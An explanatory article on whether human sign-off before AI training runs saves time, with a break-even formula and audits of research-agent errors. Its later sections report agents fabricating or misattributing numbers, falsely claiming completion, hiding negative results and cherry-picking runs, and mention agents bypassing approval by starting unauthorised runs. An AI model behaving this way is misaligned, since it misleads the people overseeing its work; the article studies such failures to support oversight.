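# Human review as quality control in automated AI research

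## What human sign-off involves, and the claim that it saves time

Human sign-off, in artificial intelligence (AI) development, is a rule that a named person must examine and approve a plan before it runs. The rule has become disputed because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its shared codebase in May 2026. Developers have also begun to use research agents, AI systems that plan, code, run and write up experiments with little or no human help.

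Some scientists and policy specialists want a person to approve any step by which an AI system would train or improve its successor. Critics object that approval takes time that a company in a race can't spare. One reply is that a reviewer who finds a serious mistake before an expensive training run can save more time than the review takes. Whether that is plausible depends on what there is to review and when.

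### How developers make a frontier model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research behind frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Developers repeat this cycle many times, at growing scale and cost.

The research begins with ideas and small experiments. A researcher or a research agent suspects that a change will help, such as a different mix of training text or a different network structure. The researcher or agent then writes the code and tests the change on a small model. Each experiment costs little, but a flawed design can still mislead. For example, if the new method gets more careful tuning than the old one, the comparison will show a gain that does not exist.

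Developers test the ideas that survive in smaller, cheaper trial runs before the large training run. They often train models of several sizes and extrapolate to the size they intend to build. The extrapolation can fail because some faults appear only at full scale.

The large training run occupies much of a developer's computing power for weeks or months. The model usually works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next fragment, while the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment more likely. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a run of this size is tricky and involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Staff save copies of the model along the way so that they can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong, but they lose the time spent since that copy was saved.

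Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A faulty scorer does more harm than a faulty exam because the model learns to produce whatever the scorer rewards. RL can also be a large training run itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused its largest planned RL run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards.

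Release is the last step and happens in stages. Developers test the finished model, commonly let their own staff use it, and then offer it to customers. Internal use needs separate attention because a model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff have access to it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not yet available to the public.

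### Where a sign-off could sit

A developer could require approval before any of these steps. The reviewer would read different material at each step and look for different kinds of mistakes.

| Approval before | What the reviewer examines | A mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A trial run | Experimental design, code | A comparison that favours the new method |
| The large training run | Training code, data, trial results, compute budget | Test questions that have leaked into the training data |
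| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, reward scoring, the limits on what the model can reach | A scorer that accepts a faked solution |
| Internal use or release | Evaluation results | A safety test that did not measure what it was meant to |

The compute budget belongs on the list because a plan without bugs can still waste compute. A run that repeats a known result, or is too small to answer its question, uses chips that another experiment needed.

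How often to stop for human review is a separate choice. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research agent with settings that range from running the whole project alone to requiring explicit approval at every stage. In between, a "Gate-Only" setting pauses at three fixed points (literature screening, experiment design and final quality review), and another brings a person in at six. The agent can also learn to pause more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it.

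AI companies already have some kind of internal approval, and OpenAI's is the best documented. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, OpenAI added a compulsory check on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company. These procedures are for deciding whether a model is safe enough to build further or to use, not for finding bugs in training code or flaws in an experiment's design. A committee equipped for one of those jobs may be poorly equipped for the other, and the claim that sign-off saves time depends on having a reviewer who reads the plan for errors.

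### The proposals that would require it

The best-known demand for human approval comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on a set of "red lines" for AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes one on self-improvement, which would bar any AI from replicating or upgrading itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, and so training successors. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

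The statement also asks governments to register training runs above a certain size, but it does not specify who should approve a run or what that person must check. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses approval but acknowledges that the criteria for making it meaningful remain unclear. The paper came out of a two-day workshop at which 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on two thresholds for concern and four recommendations. Two of the recommendations are directly relevant to approval: developers should understand how they train and test their systems even when AI does the work, and they should be able to detect unauthorised training runs. If they cannot detect such runs, an agent could bypass the approval rule by starting one itself.

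John Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed the most general version of the idea in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He suggested that developers build AI systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or dismissing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach them the necessary background and even quiz them. Schulman conceded that there would be heavy pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down. He thought a worse flaw was that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing jobs they should be allowed to do.

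Schulman was talking about AI in companies and governments generally, where training a successor is only one of many consequential actions, but his insistence on understanding has carried over into the narrower debate about automated AI research. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless and propose that independent auditors question staff about their own work. They report that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development. On the scale used, leading means doing most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output, whether or not that person understands it.

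Later proposals focus more on who is accountable for the decision. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* presents financial regulation as a model for AI, since it has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect went further in their *Statement on RSI 2026*, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same) until developers can do it safely. They complain that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, so sign-off by a developer's own employee would do little to address their concern.

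### The objection: approval costs time that competitors will not wait for

Anthropic provides the clearest technical basis for the objection. It warns that once people only review code, human review will become the bottleneck if they cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. It says this has already begun in its own code review. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

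Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the part of a process that does not speed up limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose a project takes 90 days of work that agents can do and 10 days of human review. If the agents become nine times as fast, the project takes 20 days, and review grows from a tenth of the total to half. Even if the agents' work took no time, the project would still take 10 days.

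Competition makes this worse. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, a central argument of the signatories was that a company that slows down alone risks letting its rivals move ahead. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by a single laboratory would change who leads without producing any wider deliberation. Both arguments are about slowing or pausing development, but they also apply to a review of a few days, which is a much shorter delay. If a developer loses a week in every cycle of model-building, the delays add up, and they may compound if each model helps to build its successor.

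Developers also cannot solve the problem simply by reviewing faster. Chan and colleagues observe that automated researchers generate more experiments, code and decisions to check in any given period. If reviewers cannot keep up, a sign-off rule either delays the work or becomes a formality. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check in time what agents have done.

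It is also uncertain how much a human reviewer adds. Anthropic took 129 moments in which one of its researchers had steered an investigation off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model of April 2026 to the human's choice 64% of the time. The moments were chosen because the human had gone astray, so the figure is weak evidence about people's judgement in general. On 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results don't justify dismissing human reviewers, but they weaken the assumption that reviewers will see what the model missed.

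### The reply: a review can cost less time than the mistake it prevents

In July 2026, the technology magazine Stuff wrote that each round of AI self-improvement still takes months or years because it requires human approval and a long period of training. The objection is mainly about approval, but the reply to it starts with the training.

Suppose a developer that cares only about speed is about to commit most of its chips to a two-month run. The plan contains a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would force the developer to repeat the run, roll it back or discard it. If staff discover the flaw in the sixth week, the developer has lost most of six weeks. A competent reviewer who found the flaw beforehand by spending three days on the plan would have saved much more time than the review took. The same is true for the developer's rivals, so a company that skips the review may fall behind one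 that does not.

In one respect, faster agents strengthen the argument that sign-off saves time. Anthropic writes that carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power, and that under full self-improvement the supply of computing power would largely determine the pace of progress. If so, a spoiled run wastes the resource that most limits progress. Review delays a project by its full length only when it lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, and a reviewer can often read a plan while trial runs are still going or the chips are busy with other work.

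The reply combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The claim that review catches errors has the most support in published work. Chan and colleagues count reviewing AI output for errors as part of oversight, and warn that AI systems may introduce errors more often than people do. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a research agent for machine-learning theory, keeps a person in charge because choosing a strong baseline and judging whether an experiment measures the right thing still depend on human knowledge and taste. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), on AI-assisted social science, has the claim in its subtitle and tests a system in which a person must approve the research question, the method for identifying causes and the decision to publish. If a problem remains when it is time to decide on publication, that person can end the project.

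The claim that review catches errors before the money and time are spent is stricter, because review at publication or release comes too late to do that. Bodkin and colleagues provide part of the reasoning when they say that flaws passed from automated research into a trained model are expensive to fix, because they require retraining, and may never be detected. They offer this as a reason for human understanding, but don't estimate how many such flaws a reviewer would stop. A defender of the reply must also show that the reviewer finds flaws that a trial run or an automated check would have missed, because otherwise the developer could have made the same saving without waiting for a person. An automated check here means any test that needs no human judgement when it is applied, including review by another AI system.

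The claim that review saves more time than it takes is the least developed of all. It depends on how common fatal flaws are, what share of them the reviewer finds, and how long the review takes compared with the time lost when a run fails. False rejections, in which the reviewer stops or sends back a sound plan, reduce the saving. OpenAI has made a similar claim, writing that safety "is what allows progress to go further", but this is a statement of company policy and comes with no figures. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covers a September 2026 paper on self-improving AI by scientists in China. The scientists accept that human supervision may be necessary to ensure that successive improvements bring real gains. They add that the exercise is pointless if developing and testing the next system costs more than it yields.

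No published source appears to make the full argument for large training runs. *AutoResearchClaw* comes closest, arguing that full automation lowers quality where expert judgement matters, that requiring approval at every step destroys the efficiency gain, and that people are most useful at a few important decisions, including experiment design. But it studies an agent that produces research papers, and a weak paper does not occupy a company's chips for two months, as a flawed training run could.

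## When a review saves more time than it takes

No one appears to have worked out when review saves time on large training runs, but factory engineers settled a similar question long ago. They compare the cost of inspecting every part before assembly with the cost of repairing the finished products that turn out to contain a bad one. The same comparison works for reviewing training plans if it is made in days instead of money and counts only the days that change a project's finishing date.

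### The break-even formula

Suppose a share q of the plans for large training runs that pass every automated check still contain a fatal flaw. A reviewer finds a share h of those flaws (the detection rate), and each flaw that gets through wastes L days. A review therefore prevents the loss of q × h × L days on average.

L counts only the extra days lost by finding the flaw late. It excludes the time spent correcting the flaw, because staff have to do that no matter when they find it. L is therefore smaller than the total time lost to a failed run.

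The review has two costs. It adds r days to the critical path, whether or not the plan has a flaw. The reviewer also stops some sound plans. These make up 1 − q of the total, the reviewer rejects a share f of them by mistake, and each false rejection costs c days while staff defend the plan or rework it for nothing. Subtracting both costs gives:

Expected days saved = q·h·L − r − (1 − q)·f·c

The values below are illustrative, not measured. The last column shows where each value would have to be for the review to stop saving time, if the others stay the same.

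| Quantity | Example | Review stops saving time |
|---|---|---|
| q, plans with a fatal flaw | 10% | below 7.4% |
| h, detection rate | 50% | below 37% |
| L, days lost to a missed flaw | 60 | below 44.5 |
| r, days of review on the critical path | 2 | above 2.8 |
| f, sound plans rejected | 5% | above 22% |
| c, days lost to a false rejection | 5 | above 22 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such plans, 100 contain a fatal flaw. The reviewer finds 50 of these, which saves 3,000 days. Reviewing all the plans takes 2,000 days, and the reviewer also rejects 45 of the 900 sound plans, which loses another 225 days. The reviews save a net 775 days, or about 0.8 days each.

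That is a small margin on a two-month run, and it disappears easily. If the reviewer finds only 30% of the flaws, the review saves 1.8 days but uses about 2.2, a net loss of about 0.4 days. With the detection rate back at 50%, the break-even value of L is 44.5 days, so the review still loses a little time if a flaw would set the developer back six weeks.

The gain is also uneven, because it all comes from the one review in 20 that catches a fatal flaw and saves 58 days. The other 19 only delay the project. If a developer makes ten large runs, there is about a 60% chance that its reviewer will catch no fatal flaws. Its staff could sincerely conclude that sign-off is a waste of time, even if every figure in the example were right.

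For an experiment that takes half a day, the expected saving from the same two-day review falls to 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 days, or 36 minutes, and the review loses about 2.2 days overall. Even if every plan had a fatal flaw and the reviewer found them all, two days of review would save only half a day, so it is quicker to run the experiment without a review.

### What inspection theory adds

The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a rule for deciding when to inspect parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory should divide the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing the product later. It should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than that ratio, and none if it is lower.

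In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a repair caused by a bad circuit cost $30. Testing made sense only if more than 1% of circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were, so the tests wasted almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. A department store, by contrast, did best to check every transaction. Only one in 1,000 contained a mistake, but a check cost $0.25 and a later correction cost $500.

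Deming's rule is the formula above for a reviewer who finds every flaw and never rejects a sound plan. A two-day review would then save time if more than 3.3% (2 ÷ 60) of plans had a fatal flaw. If the reviewer misses half the flaws, that threshold doubles to 6.7%, and false rejections raise it to the 7.4% in the table.

The rule assumes a stable process. Papadakis, who analysed several manufacturing cases, says it is critical that no batches made while the process was out of control reach the inspector. AI development is hardly stable, because agents, code and training methods change between large runs, so last year's share of flawed plans may be a poor guide to this year's. SPC for Excel adds that a factory that stops inspecting must still sample enough parts to know that nothing has changed. Likewise, a developer that dropped sign-off because fatal flaws were rare would need occasional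 reviews to check whether they were still rare.

In decision theory, the value of information is the most a decision-maker would give up to learn something before deciding. This limits how much time a review is worth. In the example, a perfect verdict on the plan would be worth six days (10% of 60), and the fallible reviewer's verdict is worth about 2.8. Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing, so if managers would start the run whatever the reviewer found, even an excellent reviewer would only add delay.

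The detection rate, h, must also refer only to flaws that remain after the automated checks. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) does this for software testing: its model counts a defect as found by a check only if every earlier check missed it. Suppose automated checks find half of all fatal flaws, and a person working alone would also find half. Then h is 0 if both find the same flaws, 0.5 if their chances of missing a flaw are independent, and 1 if the person finds exactly the flaws that the software misses. A developer cannot determine which case applies from a study that measures only how well people review unchecked work.

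A longer review finds more flaws, but Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra hour of checking removes less risk than the one before, and that some errors may survive any amount of checking. To apply their curve to the example, suppose that two days of review find half of the fatal flaws and that no amount of review would find more than 70%. One day would then find about 33% and save 0.7 days overall. Three days would find 59% and save 0.3 days, and four days would find 64% and lose 0.4 days. The best length would be about a day and a half.

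*Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) separates the cost of clearing a bad shipping container from the cost of rejecting a good one. The same distinction applies to training plans, because a stricter reviewer will usually catch more flaws but also stop more sound plans. In the example, ten more percentage points of detection save 0.6 days, while ten more points of false rejection lose 0.45 days. Being stricter therefore saves time unless false rejections rise by more than about 1.3 points for each extra point of detection.

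### Monitoring, overlap and inherited flaws

The example assumes that a missed flaw wastes 60 days, but staff watch a training run and may stop a bad one early. If they noticed every fatal flaw after ten days, the review would save only half a day on average, about 1.7 days less than it takes. Much less thorough monitoring could also cancel the gain. If monitoring caught some flaws after five days and missed the rest until the end of the run, and the reviewer were equally good at finding both kinds, the review would stop saving time overall once monitoring caught about 28% of fatal flaws.

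However, some flaws never show up in the measurements that staff watch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that developed over several model generations. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI contrasts this with bugs that show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training measurement. The goblins were mostly harmless, but a reward that favored something more damaging could go unnoticed in the same way. Reviewers do the most good by looking for flaws like these, because monitoring does little to limit the harm they cause.

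A flaw can also delay more than one run. Developers reuse the outputs of one model as training data for the next, and OpenAI found many goblin examples in the data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone had found the cause. An added instruction was enough to reduce the habit in OpenAI's coding tool, but if the flaw had required retraining, OpenAI would have lost time on both models. Such added delays can reverse the result for the weaker reviewer, who finds only 30% of fatal flaws. That reviewer's work takes more time than it saves when each flaw wastes 60 days, but it would break even if each flaw also wasted about 14 days on the next model.

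Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a more serious case. A technical error exposed the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the scoring system in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. A model can then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

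Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for future models would take a couple of person-weeks. It says it is speculating wildly about what happened inside Anthropic, but its suggested check, reading 100 random samples of what the scoring system received, is easy to assess. If 8% of samples were faulty, the 100 would almost certainly include at least one. For a separate error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance would be at most about 1%. The detection rate therefore depends on the kind of flaw, and a reviewer also has to know what to look for. The error was not fatal in the sense used here, since Anthropic still used the models, though it lost some confidence in their written reasoning.

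Reviewing the plan while other work is still running reduces r. Suppose the reviewer needs two days, but the trial runs continue for the first day and a half. Then r is half a day, and the gain rises from 0.8 to about 2.3 days. The reviewer would need to find only 12% of fatal flaws to break even. This works best if the plan is nearly final. If the last trial results change it, the reviewer has to examine the changes, and that extra time delays the project.

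Developers have only some of the data needed to estimate the formula's terms. Audits of AI-generated research, records of failed runs and field studies of reviewers offer partial evidence on q, L and h, but from different settings. Chan and colleagues report that little data exists on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose that companies record the share of AI-generated outputs with defects at each level of oversight, though they expect this to take more effort than their other oversight measures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a check of Mythos Preview's training tasks before the run. The check found numerous problems, which staff fixed, but it missed others, and Anthropic had not quantified its effectiveness.

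### Saved compute and saved time

A review can save computing power without bringing the finishing date closer. Suppose the large training run uses 50,000 chips and the reviewer stops one flawed run in 20 before it starts. This saves an average of 150,000 chip-days per review (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The developer loses about three quarters of that saving if the chips stand idle during reviews and false rejections, but keeps all of it if they do other useful work in the meantime.

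Review by the weaker reviewer, who finds 30% of fatal flaws, makes the project finish 0.4 days later on average but still saves 90,000 chip-days if the chips have other work to do. It might therefore appeal more to a developer short of chips than to one rushing to meet a release date.

A review can also save time when it saves little compute. An evaluation that staff have to repeat, for example, may use few chips but delay a release by a week. Cancelling a wasteful experiment that is not on the critical path frees chips, but it saves time only if another project was waiting for them. If computing power comes to determine the pace of AI research, as Anthropic expects under full self-improvement, saving compute should save time more often, though possibly for a different project from the one that waited for approval.

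### When plans have to wait for a reviewer

The two days in the example leave no room for a plan to sit unread, and a busy reviewer may not start for some time. Queueing theory has a simple result for one reviewer who takes plans in the order they arrive. If plans arrive at random and review times vary randomly in a standard way (an exponential distribution), the average time from submission to decision is:

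Average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose the reviewer can handle ten plans a week. If eight arrive each week, a plan takes half a week on average from arrival to finished review. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two weeks. The review itself takes a tenth of a week in both cases, and the rest is waiting. Random arrivals sometimes come in clusters, and a reviewer with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to catch up after one. At ten or more arrivals a week, the queue keeps growing.

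In the earlier example, reviewing a large run stopped saving time once the review added more than about 2.8 days. If none of the waiting overlaps with other work, the delay reaches that length when this reviewer receives about 7.5 plans a week. Reviewing a plan for a two-month run could therefore lose its whole expected gain if the plan waits behind plans for minor experiments. The developer could avoid this by moving plans for large runs to the front or giving them a separate reviewer.

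Uneven workloads make the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that checks AI-written drafts, most of which need only a short review. A few errors get past review and need long repairs later. In one example, the team spends an average of 0.85 hours on an AI-assisted task, compared with one hour by hand. Yet AI-assisted tasks wait longer than tasks done by hand unless more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. Reviewers of training plans would have the same problem if they also had to repair the flaws they missed.

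A long queue also affects how carefully people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a draft is worth checking only if its risk of error is above a threshold, which rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. In one of their examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common. Reviewers then let through drafts they would have examined in a quieter period. An overloaded sign-off system can therefore take longer and catch a smaller share of errors.

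If the work can't wait, some of it goes unchecked. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can check 20% of the output and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60% is checked. If output doubled and the staff stayed the same, the share would fall to 40%. The paper adds that the lower share does not make AI-generated work itself less reliable.

How often a developer requires sign-off can therefore matter more than how long each review takes. Suppose a project runs 40 half-day experiments in sequence before a 60-day run. On the example figures, a single two-day sign-off before the large run saves a net 0.8 days. Requiring the same sign-off before every experiment would save one day but add 80 days of review and nine days lost to false rejections. Running the experiments in parallel would shorten the delay, but the plans would reach the reviewer in batches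 and form a queue. One reviewer could handle six large runs a year with almost no waiting. If agents submitted 100 experiments a week, the developer would need at least 11 reviewers to keep up.

A few small experiments deserve closer attention because they determine the design of the large run. A comparison that unfairly favours a new method wastes only half a day by itself, but if nobody notices and the developer builds the large run around that method, the mistake could waste weeks. Wagner accounts for a similar effect in software, where one defect in a requirements document can cause several in the design and the code. The developer could require sign-off for these experiments, or ask the reviewer of the large run to check the trial results that the plan relies on.

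## How often audits find errors in research done by AI agents

The break-even formula depends on q, the share of plans for large training runs that still contain a fatal flaw after every automated check. No developer has published that share. The largest body of related evidence comes from audits of papers that research agents wrote. Human or AI auditors compare what a paper reports with the code, logs and result files the agent left behind. They find errors in a large proportion of papers, but many of those errors would not affect a training run.

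### Papers that do not match the work behind them

Two evaluations from 2025 provided early figures, both for models that are now old. In one, Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 12 experiments the agent proposed failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. The other evaluation, MLR-Bench, covered open-ended machine-learning research. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLR-Bench's developers found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected.

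In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a larger sample by hand. They used three coding agents: Codex from OpenAI (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code from Anthropic (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code from Moonshot AI (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, choosing its own ideas and running the experiments. Two of the researchers then compared each of the 117 papers with the agent's files.

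| Share of papers with the error | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned work missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Half of the papers had underpowered experiments, meaning experiments too small to support their conclusions, for example because the agent used one small dataset or ran each method only once. About 38% had results or settings that did not match the files, and a similar share had fake references, a category that also includes real papers cited with the wrong bibliographic details.

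No agent did best on every measure. Codex reported its work most faithfully, but it often presented its experiments as pilot studies and drew on too little evidence. A developer could trust almost every number in such a paper, but the evidence would be too thin to justify changing a training recipe. Kimi Code planned the most experiments per project (13.2, compared with 5.7 for Codex) but spent the least time on the work, and it often reported comparisons it had never run. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their papers mentioned newer ones.

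*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rate. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good paper on each problem would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote one paper per problem. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, usually because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

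The agents were given the integrity rules in advance, so not knowing them doesn't explain the result. However, the standard was strict, because a paper failed if it broke a single rule. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as Astra had.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that rules against outright cheating, such as writing the desired answer into the code, almost never caught anything. The usual problem was a paper that did not match the work the agent had done. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who only searched the files for the number would have missed most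 of these errors, which can mislead a developer as badly as invented numbers.

### Where in a project the errors arise

A reviewer who reads a plan can find only the errors already in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed breakdown of errors by stage. The study ran eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. An AI judge then searched the code, logs and reports of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure and found 12,712 instances, about 16 per run.

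The researchers compared the judge with human experts on 50 of the runs. The experts agreed with about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures they had identified. The table shows some of the most common failures at each stage.

| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measuring something easier than what the task required | 68% |
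| Planning | An experiment that does not test the stated hypothesis | 53% |
| Literature search | Too few sources examined | 55% |
| Execution | Code that does not carry out the described method | 72% |
| Execution | A test that the method could not have failed | 69% |
| Analysis | A conclusion that the method does not support | 78% |
| Writing | Overclaiming or hiding negative results | 78% |
| Self-review | Finding a critical flaw but leaving the conclusion unchanged | 83% |

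A reviewer could catch the planning failures before anything ran, and some of the execution failures by also reading the code. The errors in analysis and writing do not exist yet when a plan is reviewed. Such errors matter for a large training run only because its plan relies on reports from earlier experiments, which may contain them. A reviewer who accepts those reports without checking the underlying files would also accept any errors they contain.

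Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. In the most common failure, the agent found a critical flaw during self-review, wrote it down and still reported its original conclusion. In one run, the agent noticed that the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) was broken. It could have fixed this with one line of code, but it did not, and it opened its abstract with the claim that depended on the broken baseline.

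If developers' own agents behave this way, a reviewer could find many flaws quickly just by reading the agents' notes. But Fei and colleagues are less confident about this group of failures than about the others, because identifying them takes more judgement than spotting a contradiction between a report and a file.

### Claims that the work is finished

Agents often report that they have finished when they have not. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, all running in the Claude Code software, on 97 tasks in the natural sciences. Of the 970 runs, 849 failed, and in 641 of those (75.5%) the agent's last message contained wording that claimed completion.

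This is weaker evidence of false reporting than it may seem. The researchers searched for certain wording and did not assess what each message meant in context. A run also counted as failed if it missed a single requirement, and many failed runs had done most of the work. Apodex, which developed the benchmark, makes one of the models tested.

About 90% of successful runs contained the same kind of wording, so agents claimed completion in roughly 750 runs, of which 109 had passed. That is a pass rate of 14.5%, compared with 12.5% for all runs. An agent's claim to be finished would therefore have given a supervisor almost no information about whether it was.

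*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks that required agents to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Approving work because an agent says it checked the training code would therefore offer little protection.

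### Which errors could mislead a training decision

In this calculation, an error in a paper matters only if it could change what a developer trains or how they train it. The table sorts the main errors by whether they could do so.

| Error | Could it mislead a decision about a large run? | How often auditors found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underpowered experiment | Yes: a useless change can look like an improvement | 50% of 117 papers |
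| Test that could not fail | Yes: a method appears to work whatever it does | 69% of 800 runs |
| Code that differs from the described method | Yes: the developer may adopt something nobody tested | 72% of 800 runs |
| Overclaiming or hidden negative results | Yes: the person deciding does not see the evidence against a change | 78% of 800 runs |
| Number from the wrong run | Only if the decision depends on that number | About four in five unsupported numbers in 18 papers |
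| False claim of completion | Only if nobody checks the work | Up to 76% of 849 failed runs |
| Crash | No: staff can see it, though it costs time | Among the engineering faults, 7.9% of failures in 800 runs |
| Fake reference | No: it changes no measurement | 38% of 117 papers |

A single error rate that combines these errors is a poor guide to the value of review. For example, removing every fake reference from Kimi Code's papers would not make the experiments any safer to build on.

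Some of the misleading errors are also hard to see in a finished paper. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two research systems that found leaked test data, misuse of metrics and selection of favourable results after the fact, much of it invisible in the manuscripts. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce results from published machine-learning papers and succeeded in 73 of 372 runs. In 46 runs the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong artifact. For seven of the papers, the settings listed with the released model differed from those in the paper, so an agent could easily test the wrong thing, which can still produce a plausible number.

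Weak ideas are a separate problem, because they can waste compute without misleading anyone. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5 to improve on existing methods for five machine-learning problems, with three runs on each. It succeeded in one of the 15 runs. They list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults. A reviewer who stopped every unpromising project early could have saved compute, but might also have stopped the successful one, which beat the solution in the original human paper.

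### How an underpowered experiment slows a large run

Suppose an agent tests a change to the training recipe that has no effect on quality. It trains one small model with the change and one without, and recommends the change if the score rises by at least 0.5 points. Scores vary by chance, because each run starts from different random numbers. If the standard deviation of a single score is 0.5 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is:

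0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 points

The useless change then has about a 24% chance of passing. If the agent tests 20 such changes, it will recommend about five. If each of those five makes training 1% slower, together they would add about three days to a 60-day run without improving the model.

The remedy is to repeat the experiment. If the agent trained five small models with each change and five without, the chance of a useless change appearing to work would fall to about 6%, and the delay would shrink to less than a day. A reviewer could spot the problem before the large run, because the plan or the trial results would show how many times the agent had trained each version.

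Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing, if at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that the task did not allow.

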